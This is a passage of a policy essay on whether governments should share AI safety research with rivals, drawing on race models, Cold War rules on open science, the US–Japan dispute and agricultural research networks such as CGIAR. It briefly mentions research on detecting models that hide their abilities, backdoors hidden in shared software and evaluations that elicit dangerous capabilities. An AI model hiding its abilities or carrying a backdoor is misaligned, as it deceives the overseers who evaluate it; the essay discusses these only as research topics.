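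*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies as AI increasingly takes over AI research. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. It always uses 5% for safety, and the resulting knowledge reduces the danger at every later stage. In the main scenario, the companies use 50% for capability, finish the period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that best serves their joint interests, they would take 69 months and face a chance of about 6%. Gan borrowed the 75% scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and it is not an estimate of the actual risk.

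Gan then assumes that safety research becomes 25% more productive, which is roughly what might happen if companies could build on good published work. If the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they raise their capability spending to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. The faster pace cancels about a quarter of the improvement, and between 26% and 34% of the larger improvements that Gan tried. In these cases, risk compensation reduces the benefit of better safety research but doesn't reverse it.

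None of these race models explains how much anyone will choose to spend on safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at a rate set outside the model. In Gan's model, companies produce safety knowledge from a fixed share of their computing power. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states choose how cautiously to deploy, but their knowledge arrives by chance. A government therefore cannot use these models to predict whether a rival would cut its own safety budget after receiving free research, the same crowding-out problem that arose among non-rival countries.

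The models also depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how strongly deployment responds to a fall in accident risk and how much one state minds another's success. The theory can identify conditions under which sharing would backfire. Researchers would need other evidence to find out how often it does. They would have to compare what developers released before and after a safety method became available, and separate the method's effect from that of other changes. Until someone does this, the possibility of risk compensation is a reason to examine particular methods closely, but only a weak reason for general secrecy.

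### Entanglement

In the opening example, B gained a competitive advantage because safer products were easier to sell. Sometimes a safety method gives a more direct advantage by making the model itself more capable. This overlap between safety and capability is called entanglement.

The standard example of safety research that also makes models more useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer trains a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then trains the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer a refusal to instructions for making a weapon, the original model learns to refuse. But people also prefer answers that are clear and do what the user asked, so the same training makes the model more useful. A government could hardly give a rival this method for teaching refusals without also giving it a way to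 make its models more helpful.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions human feedback as a case in which safer models also perform better. It gives another example from testing. Testers often try to draw out a model's best performance, because they may otherwise miss a dangerous ability. Telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some of their products.

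Safety methods vary a good deal in how closely they are entangled with capabilities. The United States could give the Soviet Union basic designs for locks on nuclear weapons because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. A method for checking how much computing power a company used to train a model probably does little to improve any model.

Entanglement is not always a reason for secrecy, either. In Gan's model, companies slow down to the pace of the common rule if they all publish every capability finding immediately, because none can then get ahead. But this result requires complete and immediate publication, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals, so it doesn't apply to a government that publishes entangled research while its rival keeps everything secret.

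### Which research is easiest to share

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could make the most advanced AI systems everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways. It could help the rival more than the giver and so narrow the giver's lead. It could expose other secrets, as when researchers need details of a country's power or communications networks to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack would do. Finally, it could give the rival a chance to cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

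They then applied these risks to four areas of research.

| Research area | What makes cooperation easier | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They mostly check claims that someone has already made | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's security, or a partner may build in a hidden way to cheat |
| Shared protocols | They mostly write down what all sides already know | States may push for standards that favour their own companies |
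| Infrastructure | General software for running tests usually reveals few secrets | A rival may use shared computing power or tools to build more capable models |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers need little secret information | Tests of weapons knowledge may reveal secrets, and methods for drawing out a model's best performance may improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols, mainly because neither requires one side to teach the other much that is new. Their definition of verification includes confirming that a company used no more computing power than it declared. A protocol might define what counts as an AI incident and who should hear about it. Infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for many purposes. Evaluations are risky when they test abilities that matter to national security. A developer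 who wants a dangerous ability can also use a good test of it to measure progress.

Every area has exceptions. For example, mathematical methods for proving that a model has some property might reveal features its developer did not know about, while basic research on what makes a test reliable seems fairly safe to share.

Bucknall and colleagues reached these judgements by reasoning and did not test them on past collaborations. Such a test may be possible, since American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, even though talks between their governments have been much more limited. The analysis also covers only the risks of each area and leaves the benefits for later work. This omission matters for protocols, since an agreement that only records what everyone already knows may be easy to reach partly because it changes little.

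Publishing a paper gives a rival no access to the sharing country's computers, so it creates fewer opportunities for sabotage than a joint project does. However, a joint project lets the country exclude a partner that misbehaves, which publication does not.

The case for sharing research freely with a rival seems strongest for verification. Both sides have to trust a method before they can use it to check an agreement, and they are more likely to trust one they can inspect or helped to build. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in the open and paying people who find flaws, which would make it harder to hide a way to cheat. Better verification would also make it easier for rivals to agree on restraint, since each could check whether the other was secretly moving ahead.

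## The American rule on open research since 1985

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was improving its weapons with research that American scientists published. Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, accused the Soviets of exploiting scientific exchanges to gather military technology. Lawrence Brady of the Commerce Department compared the KGB's network abroad to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner". In 1982, Defense Department officials noticed that Soviet and East European visitors were attending an optics conference in San Diego. They warned speakers, many of them only days before the conference, that presenting unclassified papers might break export rules or the terms of their contracts. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

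That study is usually called the Corson report, after Dale Corson, the former president of Cornell University who chaired its panel. The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, much of it useful to its military, but very little of it through universities or open publication. The panel's intelligence specialists had no concrete evidence linking academic channels to particular losses, although they were sure that the Soviets meant to use those channels. The lack of evidence is a fairly weak sign that those channels were safe, because reading a journal in a Moscow library leaves no trace. The panel worried more about the know-how that visitors pick up by working on a project for a long time.

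It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless a technology met all four of its conditions. The technology had to be developing quickly, with a short path from basic science to application. It had to have direct military uses, or be dual-use and involve production techniques. Soviet access had to bring a significant military benefit in the near term. And the United States had to be the only source, or the other sources had to be friendly countries that guarded the technology equally well. If a technology met all four but did not warrant secrecy, a contract could bar researchers from named countries or give the funding agency 60 days to request, but not order, changes to a manuscript.

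The National Academies panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. Controls would slow American research too, and in practice anything available inside the United States was also available abroad.

### What the 1985 directive protects

President Reagan turned most of this advice into policy in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive is about a page long and covers federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories.

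An official applying the directive must first decide whether a project is fundamental research, meaning basic or applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. Because applied work counts, a university study of how to detect whether a model is hiding its abilities would qualify. The definition excludes proprietary research, as well as industrial development, design and production, because their results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons. Since the definition depends partly on custom, some kinds of AI safety work might lose their protection if researchers stopped publishing them.

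Before awarding a grant or contract, the funding agency must decide whether to classify the research, and it must review its grants periodically. If it leaves fundamental research unclassified, it may not restrict how researchers carry out or report the work unless a statute allows it. The directive therefore rules out most of the Corson panel's intermediate restrictions.

Relying on classification has two advantages. Researchers know before they start whether their work is restricted, which the speakers in San Diego did not. Agencies also have a reason to classify sparingly, because most universities refuse secret work or do it only off campus, and an agency that classifies a project may lose the people best able to do it.

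The directive's weak point is its exception for statutes. Federal law separately controls information about nuclear weapons and exports of military and dual-use technology. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities, instead described the directive as excluding university research from export controls. The main export regulations do exempt fundamental research, but through their own provisions, which the government can change.

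Officials have needed reminding of the rule. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* describes how defence agencies placed more restrictions on unclassified research after the attacks of September 2001, and how an under secretary of defense told them to stop in 2008. His successor, Ashton Carter, later issued a nearly identical memorandum, and the Federation could not tell what had prompted it.

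The directive limits what the government may forbid, but it does not oblige anyone to publish, and it did not make papers free to read. A scientist in Osaka could use American research if a library there paid for the journal, and by the 1980s many Americans thought Japan was benefiting too much from this access.

### The complaint about Japan

Japan was an ally and a commercial rival. Its critics said that Japanese companies built products on basic science that American taxpayers had paid for, while Japan did little basic science of its own. A typical example, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Technology Must Travel 2-Way Street* from early 1988, called the flow of technology a "one-way street" and blamed it for the American trade deficit. About 7,000 Japanese graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were studying science and engineering in the United States, compared with just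 over 1,000 Americans in Japan. Proposed remedies included Japanese money for basic research, with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, deciding how to spend it.

These figures measure researchers' access to each other's laboratories, not how much Japan gained from published papers. The *Japan Science And Technology Agreement* (1988), signed that June, was also largely about access. The two governments promised each other's researchers comparable access to major government-supported programmes and facilities. They also promised equitable contributions, fellowships, and the widest possible dissemination of information consistent with their laws. A separate annex dealt with patents and confidential business information. So the United States kept publishing and asked Japan to be equally open.

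American negotiators had also wanted money. Greene's *U.S. Toughens Stance On Japan Science Pact* reported that they had asked Japan to join a large American-led project, probably the space station or a giant particle accelerator. According to Mervis's *Reagan Aides Question His Pact With Japan*, White House hardliners doubted after the signing that Japan would keep its word.

Japan responded to the criticism by offering more fellowships, but the number of Western scientists who came did not rise dramatically. It also offered to fund an international programme on manufacturing, but an American official dismissed the offer as a veiled attempt to get American technology. In 1995 Japan passed a law committing the government to support science, and it later pledged to double public research spending. Issues in Science and Technology's *Engaging an Independent Japan* attributes these later reforms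 mainly to Japan's own needs and advises Americans to drop the free-rider charge. This fits Olson and Zeckhauser's view that lecturing smaller allies about fairness achieved little.

Other economists questioned whether Japan had been free-riding at all. According to *National policies for technical change* (1996), research results are in some ways a public good but "certainly not a free good", because a company must spend its own money to turn a finding into a product. Nearly all of Japanese companies' research staff had trained in Japanese universities at Japanese expense. Published science also seemed to contribute less to industry than the complaint implied. Articles in refereed journals made up only about 7% of the sources cited in American patents granted in 1994.

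Martin and Tang (2007), in *The benefits from publicly funded research*, also stress absorptive capacity. They add that many of the benefits stay near where the research is done, because they depend on trained graduates and personal contacts, and that doing research gives a country better access to research elsewhere.

This reply shows that Japan paid to use American science, but not that it paid a fair share of the cost of producing it. A company that spends 10 to apply a finding that cost someone else 100 has done well. Patent citations are also a rough measure, since they miss whatever an engineer learned as a student. If the reply is right, it also weakens part of the case for free release, because a published paper is worth less to foreigners than supporters of free release tend to assume.

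The dispute has since shifted to China. The Washington think tank ITIF (2021) complained that China concentrates on later-stage research that benefits its own companies and relies on American-funded basic science.

### Free access to papers

The American government now wants everyone to be able to read the research it funds. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, began requiring free access in 2008 but allowed a delay of up to a year after publication. That policy made more than 1.5 million articles free to read, according to the notice of the policy that replaced it (Federal Register, 2024). In August 2022, the White House science office issued a memorandum telling every agency that funds research to end the delay.

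NIH planned to comply from the end of 2025, but its new director, Jay Bhattacharya, moved the date forward to 1 July 2025. He wrote in NIH's *Accelerating Access to Research Results* (2025) that "maximum transparency" was the agency's default position. Authors must now deposit the accepted version of each paper in a public archive, which releases it on the day of publication. The Biden administration wrote this policy and the Trump administration accelerated it, so it has support from both parties.

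The NSF's 2026 draft policy would also end its 12-month delay, as R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access, disallows grant funds to pay for it* reports. The draft covers data and conference papers as well as journal articles, which makes it more relevant to AI than the NIH policy, since AI researchers publish mainly at conferences.

Making papers free to read can be expensive for authors. Some publishers allow immediate release only for a fee, which ranges from almost $5,000 to almost $13,000 a paper, according to R&D World's *The NIH tried to make research more accessible*. The total could reach $104 million a year, according to an analysis reported in *NIH open-access rule could cost researchers $104M a year, analysis finds* (Twenter, 2026). Ryus and Melnick (2026), in *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy*, warn that the policy lets more people read research but may limit who can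 afford to publish it. NIH has promised to cap the fees it will pay. The NSF draft would stop researchers from using grants for publication costs, though it does not define those costs.

Preprints, which authors post online before journal review, avoid most of the expense. On 3 December 2026, NIH announced plans to propose requiring a preprint of every manuscript its researchers submit to a journal. In *NIH Finally Gets Serious About Preprints*, Marcum (2026) welcomed the plan because voluntary guidance had not persuaded enough researchers to post them. AI researchers already post most of their work as preprints.

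The European Union requires data from research it funds to be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Researchers must make data open unless they have a good reason not to, such as privacy, security or plans to exploit the results commercially. Directive 189 does not require researchers to publish, but it gives agencies far fewer grounds for restricting research. The European rule suits safety tests well, because a team could publish its method but withhold the questions so that developers can't train models on them. Its drawback is that a cautious official can interpret "necessary" very broadly, whereas an American researcher with an unclassified grant can usually publish without asking permission.

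### Reading and using

People who can read a paper for free may still have no right to reuse its contents. Under the NIH policy, authors give the government a licence to reproduce, publish and otherwise use their manuscripts "for Federal purposes", as quoted in the University of Idaho Library's *NIH Public Access Requirements*. That licence does not let other readers republish or translate the manuscripts.

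Since 1980, the Bayh–Dole Act has let American universities own patents on inventions they make with federal money. A university could therefore publish a safety method in a free paper and still charge companies for using it. Patents apply only in the countries that grant them, so a foreign developer could use a method patented only in the United States in its own country without paying, while its American competitor would have to pay.

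Code needs a licence as well, because copyright protects it automatically. Work by federal employees is an exception, since nobody can copyright it in the United States. But Marcum points out that publishers still put these employees' papers behind paywalls, so Americans may have to pay for a paper that they are free to copy. The exception does not apply abroad, so a foreign user of a federal laboratory's code may still need permission. For a safety tool to be free in every sense, its owner has to publish the paper, put an open licence on the code, and give up any patent rights or license them without charge.

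### Arguments for free release

Once a government has paid for a safety method, sharing it with another user costs almost nothing, and charging for it prevents some useful work, as Arrow argued. This is a reason to give foreign users the same terms as domestic ones, provided that benefits to foreign users count.

Some of the benefits to other countries return to the country that funded the research, which matters to a finance ministry that may count only gains to its own taxpayers. VoxEU published an analysis in which research in the rest of the world benefits the domestic economy, and a foreign team that improves a published method will often publish the improvement. The size of the gain is uncertain. *The economic impact of open science* describes a model in which free access raises the return on a country's research by making 1% to 10% more of its knowledge usable. The increase in usable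 knowledge is an assumption, so the results show what it would be worth but not whether free access produces it.

Taxpayers also have a claim to read the research they have paid for without paying a publisher for it again. This is the most popular argument for public access, but it applies only to American taxpayers. A Brazilian engineer has paid no American taxes and benefits only because a website open to all Americans is, in practice, open to everyone. The claim is also weaker than it sounds, since taxpayers pay for plenty of military research that they never see. The government owes them a good use of their money, which occasionally requires secrecy, but it still has to explain why a particular result should be secret.

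A better reason to include foreigners is that they can check the work. The Corson panel wrote that science depends on critical review of findings by scientists worldwide. A faulty safety test is particularly dangerous because developers may rely on it when they decide to release a model, and the person who finds the fault may work in any country. A government could instead ask a few trusted reviewers to check the test privately. That would catch some mistakes, but the people who choose the reviewers often want the test to work. Unrestricted publication doesn't guarantee a check either, since nobody has to read the paper.

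A country also protects itself when foreign developers make fewer mistakes. Suppose a safety method costs $20 million to develop, and releasing it for free lowers the expected damage at home from accidents abroad by $30 million. The country should then publish the method even if it cares nothing for foreigners and earns nothing from them. This argument applies mainly to foreign users, and it has no real equivalent in the dispute with Japan, where American taxpayers gained little from better Japanese televisions. The argument is weaker if foreign developers don't adopt the method, or if they use the extra safety to take more risk. If only three companies matter, the government could also give the method to just those three.

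### Arguments against free release

A more careful version of the complaint about Japan is that a government should prefer research whose benefits stay at home, because it taxes its own citizens and could have spent the money on their hospitals. If foreign companies use the results to take business from domestic ones, taxpayers lose their jobs because of research they paid for. This objection applies only to foreign users, and would justify giving the results to every domestic company.

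For most commercial science, the evidence on local benefits is a reasonable answer to the objection, because much of what a country pays for stays there as trained people and working laboratories. Safety research also brings a return by lowering risk. The objection remains serious for a small country with no frontier developer, because its researchers might move to where the developers are.

Aiding a military rival is more serious than losing sales. The Corson panel's conclusion that papers did little harm dates from a time when using a result usually meant building something difficult, such as a laser or a guidance system. Someone who downloads AI code can run it the same day. The reassuring evidence from 1982 may therefore not apply to AI, but the panel's four conditions still seem useful. AI develops quickly and has military uses, and some safety methods also make models more capable (entanglement).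 A method for drawing out a model's best performance at hacking might meet the first three conditions. Few safety methods would meet the fourth, because British, Chinese and private researchers work on the same problems and often publish, so keeping an American method secret would delay a rival by a few months at most.

Misuse is different because the dangerous reader may live anywhere. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may itself contain instructions that would be as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. If the risk is real, it justifies withholding the details from the American public too, despite taxpayers' claim to read them. Researchers can usually publish the method and the general result without the hazardous part. The government can also decline to fund the work, as the NSF draft would for research that makes infectious agents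 more dangerous, though the draft exempts work done purely on computers.

Finally, a country that publishes all its research can no longer trade it for something else, such as a rival's restraint, as in Stafford and Trager's bargain. The best reply to this objection is the 1988 agreement. Japanese libraries already held American papers, but the United States still got promises of laboratory access, fellowships and shared costs because Japanese researchers also wanted places in American laboratories. Those promises had modest effects, however, and a rival that can get what it needs from published code would have less reason to make them.

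## Agricultural research in the United States and in CGIAR

American states have shared farm research for more than a century on terms much like those between countries. Each state pays for research at its own university, farmers in other states use the results, and no state can tax another's farmers for the benefit. Economists have long records of state research spending and farm performance, so they can estimate how much of the benefit goes to other states, whereas estimates of the benefit to other countries were mostly guesswork in the dispute with Japan.

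The Hatch Act of 1887 gave every state $15,000 a year for an agricultural experiment station, usually attached to its agricultural college. As a condition of the money, the stations had to publish a bulletin or report at least once every three months and send free copies to newspapers and, as far as they could afford it, to any farmer who asked.

Much of the stations' output was seed. A new wheat variety carries the breeder's work in seed that reproduces itself, and soil, rainfall and plant disease do not follow state borders. A state's breeding programme therefore helps a few neighbours a great deal but does little for most other states. Kansas State University released a winter wheat called Jagger in 1994, and it later became one of the main varieties in Oklahoma as well, but it would have been of little use in Florida.

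Congress has since replaced the flat payment with a formula that depends largely on how many farmers and other rural people a state has. States must match the federal money one-to-one from non-federal sources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Land-Grant University System*. Matching can encourage a state to spend more by making each extra dollar cheaper, but the Hatch match does this only until the state has matched its full grant. A state that receives $5 million and already spends $20 million of its own gets no more federal money if it spends another dollar. For that state the grant is a lump sum, and the legislature may respond by spending less of the state's own money.

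Congress also reserves part of the money for problems that concern more than one state. A station can use this part only for work with another station, the federal Agricultural Research Service or a college, according to *The Hatch Act of 1887 (Multistate Research Fund)* from NIFA, the federal institute that administers the grants. This funding suits problems like wheat rust, because the spores blow north from Texas to the Dakotas and every state on the way gains from a resistant variety.

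### How much of the benefit leaves the state

*The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research* (Alston, Andersen and colleagues, 2011) found that a dollar of a state's research spending returned an average of 21 dollars to that state, and 32 dollars when gains in other states were included, so about a third of the benefit went to other states. Own-state returns ranged from about 2 to 58 dollars, and total returns from about 10 to 70. A state with a low own-state return has much less reason to pay for research than one with a high return, even if the country would gain from both.

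The same four economists set out the method at length in their 2010 book *Persistence Pays*. They measured how much output the farms of 48 states got from their land, labour, machinery and other inputs between 1949 and 2002. Then they related changes in this productivity to earlier research spending by the state, the federal government and other states. A year's spending could affect productivity for up to 50 years, with the largest effect after about 24. Another state's research counted for more if the two states' farms produced a similar mix of goods, so Iowa's work on maize and soybeans counted heavily for Illinois and very little for Florida.

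Those weights rest on assumptions about where knowledge travels, because nobody can observe it directly. Two states may grow the same crop in such different climates that neither can use the other's varieties, and the model would still count a spillover between them. Research spending and farm productivity also both rose fairly smoothly for decades, which makes it hard to tell how long research takes to raise productivity, or how much of the growth came from private seed and machinery companies. Alston, James and colleagues (2010) acknowledge in *Interpretation and Assessment of Benefit-Cost Findings*, a chapter of the book, that they had to impose "a great deal of structure" on their models.

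The figures are still hard to reconcile with the view that free-riding is the main reason states spend too little. If 21:1 is even roughly right, a legislature that cared only about its own residents should have spent far more than it did. Delay probably explains part of this. Because the benefits arrive over several decades, the two ratios translate to annual rates of return of 9% and 10%, which are good but much less impressive. A governor who funds a breeding programme will also have left office long before most farmers plant the new varieties.

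### Free seed and the breeders who could use it

There is no world government to tax people and correct the same problem between countries. The nearest substitute is CGIAR, a network of publicly funded research centres that began in 1971 as the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research. Alston, Pardey and Rao (2020), in *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research*, trace its roots to efforts in the 1940s to improve staple crops in poor countries. The network started with four existing centres. Seven more joined in the 1970s, mostly to work on crops and livestock, and another six in the 1980s and 1990s to work on forests, fish and the environment. The best known are the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines and the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center near Mexico City, usually called CIMMYT after its Spanish name.

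The history of CIMMYT's most famous wheat shows how far seed can travel when nobody restricts it. Japanese breeders released a short-stemmed variety called Norin 10 in 1935. Short stems help because tall wheat tends to fall over when it gets enough fertiliser to produce a heavy head of grain. An American scientist working for the occupation authorities sent some of its seed home in 1946, and Orville Vogel, a breeder in Washington state, crossed it with local wheats. Vogel passed some of the offspring to Norman Borlaug, who was breeding wheat in Mexico. Borlaug's short varieties went to India and Pakistan in the 1960s, and breeders in the United States and Australia later used their descendants.

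The centres give away seed of both finished varieties, which are ready for farmers to plant, and breeding lines, which have a useful trait, such as disease resistance, and can be crossed by local breeders with varieties suited to the area. CIMMYT sends sets of lines to breeders around the world, who grow them beside their own wheats and report how they did. The breeders may keep whatever does well, cross it again and release the result under a local name.

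India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966. The grain was red, and Indian cooks preferred amber wheat for flatbread. India already had a research service, whose wheat breeders selected amber-grained plants from Mexican material and released them as Kalyan Sona and Sonalika. These varieties spread across much of the north.

A country without breeders had to wait for a finished variety that happened to suit it, and in much of sub-Saharan Africa that took decades. The centres first tried varieties from Asia and Latin America there, with poor results. African farmers also relied more on crops such as cassava and millet, which breeders had worked on far less than wheat and rice. These countries could get the seed as freely as India could, but they lacked the capacity to adapt it.

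### What the new varieties did

The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin led the largest attempt to measure the effect. In *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (2001), a study for CGIAR, they traced more than 8,000 varieties of eleven crops from 1965 to 1998 and used pedigrees to identify those with ancestors from the international centres. More than a third of all the varieties came from crosses made at the centres. By 1998, modern varieties covered about four-fifths of the area planted with these crops in Asia but only a little over a quarter in sub-Saharan Africa.

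*Assessing the Impact of the Green Revolution, 1960 to 2000* (Evenson and Gollin, 2003) used a model of world food markets to estimate that, without the new varieties, yields in developing countries would have been about a fifth lower in 2000 and crop prices at least a third higher. When only the international centres were removed in the model, yields fell by less than a tenth, because national breeders would have produced many of the improvements anyway.

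That second result is the relevant one for judging CGIAR, and advocates often claim a larger effect. *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026) acknowledges that the centres cannot take all the credit for the doubling of rice yields and the tripling of wheat and maize yields, but says that without them productivity would be "a fraction of current levels". That is hard to reconcile with a loss of less than a tenth. However, the scenario behind the lower figure is itself uncertain, because nobody knows how good the national programmes would have been without decades of free breeding lines and training from the centres.

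Countries that adopt new seed often improve their roads, irrigation and fertiliser supply at the same time, so a simple comparison of countries would overstate the seed's effect. To address this, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two blades of grass*, used differences in when suitable varieties of each crop became available. They estimate that high-yield varieties raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. This estimate covers all high-yield varieties, whoever bred them, and does not separate out the CGIAR centres' share.

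Free seed did not make every farmer better off. As Evenson and Gollin explain, consumers generally gained because food became cheaper, but farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than prices did. Suppose two farmers each sell grain for $10 a sack and spend $8 to grow it. A new variety cuts the first farmer's cost to $6, and the larger harvests push the price down to $9. The first farmer's profit rises from $2 to $3 a sack, while the profit of the second, whose land doesn't suit the variety, falls to $1. Mantell (2003), reporting on the study for the news service SciDev.Net, noted that farmers in less favourable regions such as sub-Saharan Africa did particularly badly.

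### Half a century of returns

Alston, Pardey and Rao valued CGIAR's spending over five decades at about $60 billion in 2016 dollars, including interest added to older spending to make it comparable with later benefits. They estimated the return in three ways.

| Method | What it compares | Benefit for each dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting earlier studies | The benefits and costs of particular research programmes | About $10 (the median) |
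| Adding up nine large successes | A quarter of their benefits with the cost of every centre | $7.50 |
| Starting from farm productivity | Half the value of productivity growth in developing countries with all public research there, including CGIAR's | About $10 |

The collection of earlier studies is the easiest evidence to doubt. Economists had produced 440 estimates of returns for every billion dollars of CGIAR's annual spending, compared with 47 for public farm research in developing countries generally. Few people commission studies of crop varieties that farmers did not adopt. The programmes that get evaluated are likely to be the better ones, so the median may overstate the return on an ordinary programme.

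The second method avoids most of that selection problem because it counts the cost of everything CGIAR did between 1960 and 2010, but only the benefits of the nine successes. Those successes, all new crop varieties, produced benefits of $1,783 billion. Crediting CGIAR with a quarter of that is an assumption. A tenth would also be reasonable, and would give a return of about $3 for each dollar spent. CGIAR would have broken even with credit for only a little over 3%.

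The productivity method depends on a similar judgement about how much growth came from research. If the share were a quarter instead of half, the estimated return would fall to about $5. Because the method measures the joint return to CGIAR and national research, it is more a check on whether the other figures are plausible than a separate estimate for the centres.

The Supporters of Agricultural Research Foundation, an advocacy organisation, paid for the 2020 study. The journal version, *Payoffs to a half century of CGIAR research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2022), also gives a return of about 10:1. The return on additional spending remains uncertain. The 2020 report recommends at least doubling public spending on farm research and finds no sign of diminishing returns, but the fifty-year average includes gains from developing the short-stemmed wheats and rices of the 1960s, which cannot be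 repeated.

### What the donors got back

These estimates leave out gains in rich countries, which were substantial. Pardey, Alston and colleagues (1996), in *Hidden harvest*, studied American use of wheat from CIMMYT and rice from the institute in the Philippines and concluded that taxpayers' contributions to CGIAR had been repaid many times over. USAID (2022), the American aid agency, puts the gain at between $3.4 billion and $15.6 billion from 1960 to 1993. Weltagrarbericht's *Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology* cites a finding that CIMMYT wheats saved Australian growers $747 million between 1973 and 1984.

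The top of the American range is more than four times the bottom, largely because economists disagree about how to divide the credit for a variety. A Kansas wheat might have one grandparent from CIMMYT. If any CIMMYT ancestor is enough, the centre gets credit for the whole improvement. If each generation halves the credit, it gets a quarter. If only the breeder who made the final cross counts, it gets nothing. None of these rules is obviously right, since the grandparent may have supplied one vital gene or nothing useful.

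When Ron Johnson, the American ambassador to Mexico, announced new funding for CIMMYT, he said that nearly 60% of American wheat acreage benefits from varieties derived from the centre's wheat, according to Mexico News Daily's *US invests $40 million in Mexican agricultural research center*. The figure shows how widely American breeders have used CIMMYT's lines, but not how much lower yields would be without them.

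Even a precise figure for past gains would not settle how much the United States should contribute. If other donors keep the centres running, American farmers get most of the benefit whether or not the United States pays. A government acting only in its own interest would therefore consider what its contribution adds. That depends on whether other donors would replace its money, and on what the centres work on, because a donor can press for research on diseases that threaten its own crops.

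Free research also has a cost to donors that grow the same crops. When better seed increases harvests abroad, the world price falls, and American wheat farmers who export grain lose some of what they gained from lower costs. Congress responded in 1986 with the Bumpers Amendment, sponsored by Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas. It bars American aid for research on crops that a foreign country would export in competition with American farmers, except for work that mainly helps those farmers or feeds hungry people.

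### Who pays for the centres

Five funders provided 45% of CGIAR's $812 million in funding in 2017, and ten provided 60%. Eight of these ten were rich countries or organisations based in one, and the other two were Mexico and India, according to Alston, Pardey and Rao. Middle- and low-income countries together paid 8.5%. Olson and Zeckhauser would have expected this pattern in 1971, when rich countries did most of the world's farm research. It is harder to defend now that middle-income countries spend more on public farm research than rich countries do and produce 72% of the world's farm output by value.

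Rich donors also increasingly earmark their money for projects of their own choosing. This has cut the share that the centres can spend as they see fit from about 80% in 1971 to 50% in 2000, and the share has been very low since 2010. A minister can point to a project on drought-tolerant maize in Kenya more easily than to a share of a gene bank, where a centre keeps old varieties in cold storage. Earmarking gives donors some private benefit from a shared good, which may keep them paying. But breeding a new variety takes about a decade, so a three-year project can end before it produces seed of one.

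Total funding, adjusted for inflation, surged after the global food crisis, rose above $1 billion in 2014, and fell to about $800 million by 2018. Donors were cutting back while economists were telling them that each dollar returned about ten. They may have doubted the estimates. The returns also go mostly to people who do not vote in donor countries, and research whose benefits are decades away is easy to cut when a ministry has to reduce spending.

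### The American cuts of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, which had been paying universities, companies and international centres about $150 million a year for farm research. The money was part of the Feed the Future programme, which Congress had renewed two years earlier with broad support from both parties (Genetic Literacy Project, *With indiscriminate cuts to food programs, the U.S., not nature, is destabilizing*, 2026).

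According to *America's Retreat From Agricultural Science* (Alcorn 2026), other donors also reduced their funding at about the same time, and CIMMYT lost roughly 40% of its budget. In theory, those donors had a reason to pay more when another contributor paid less. This is only one episode, and European governments had their own reasons to reduce aid, but it suggests that a research network cannot count on other donors to replace a large one that leaves.

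The cuts reached American universities too. The Pulitzer Center reports that Kansas State University's laboratory for climate-resilient cereals was the only Feed the Future laboratory to keep its federal funding, and that this funding is renewed only one year at a time. The laboratory's former interim director credited the state's senior senator with saving it. Annual renewal is poorly suited to experiments that last several growing seasons.

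The United States has since restored some of the funding, on the grounds that this serves American interests. It awarded CIMMYT $40 million, which CIMMYT says will pay for drought- and heat-tolerant maize and wheat, the conservation of genetic resources, digital tools and early warning of crop pests. The ambassador justified the award as a matter of American food security and leadership. The State Department's *State Department Announces Feed the Future Innovation Labs to Support Agriculture Research* likewise promises "direct returns for American taxpayers" from eight university laboratories, whose subjects include coffee, cacao and peanuts. This rationale favours research whose benefits an American voter would recognise.

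CGIAR set out a 2026 and 2027 budget for its pooled funds, the money that donors do not tie to a single centre or project, and planned to review its funding projections each year (CGIAR, 2025). By June 2026, its programmes were revising their plans for the year to fit updated funding scenarios (CGIAR, 2026).

### Who owns the seed

CGIAR's principles on intellectual assets, which took effect in 2012, treat what its centres produce as international public goods. The centres must make their results widely available, and may seek a patent or similar right only when it would help others improve the invention or bring it to more of the people CGIAR aims to serve. The Bayh–Dole Act gives American universities much more freedom to patent inventions and charge for their use.

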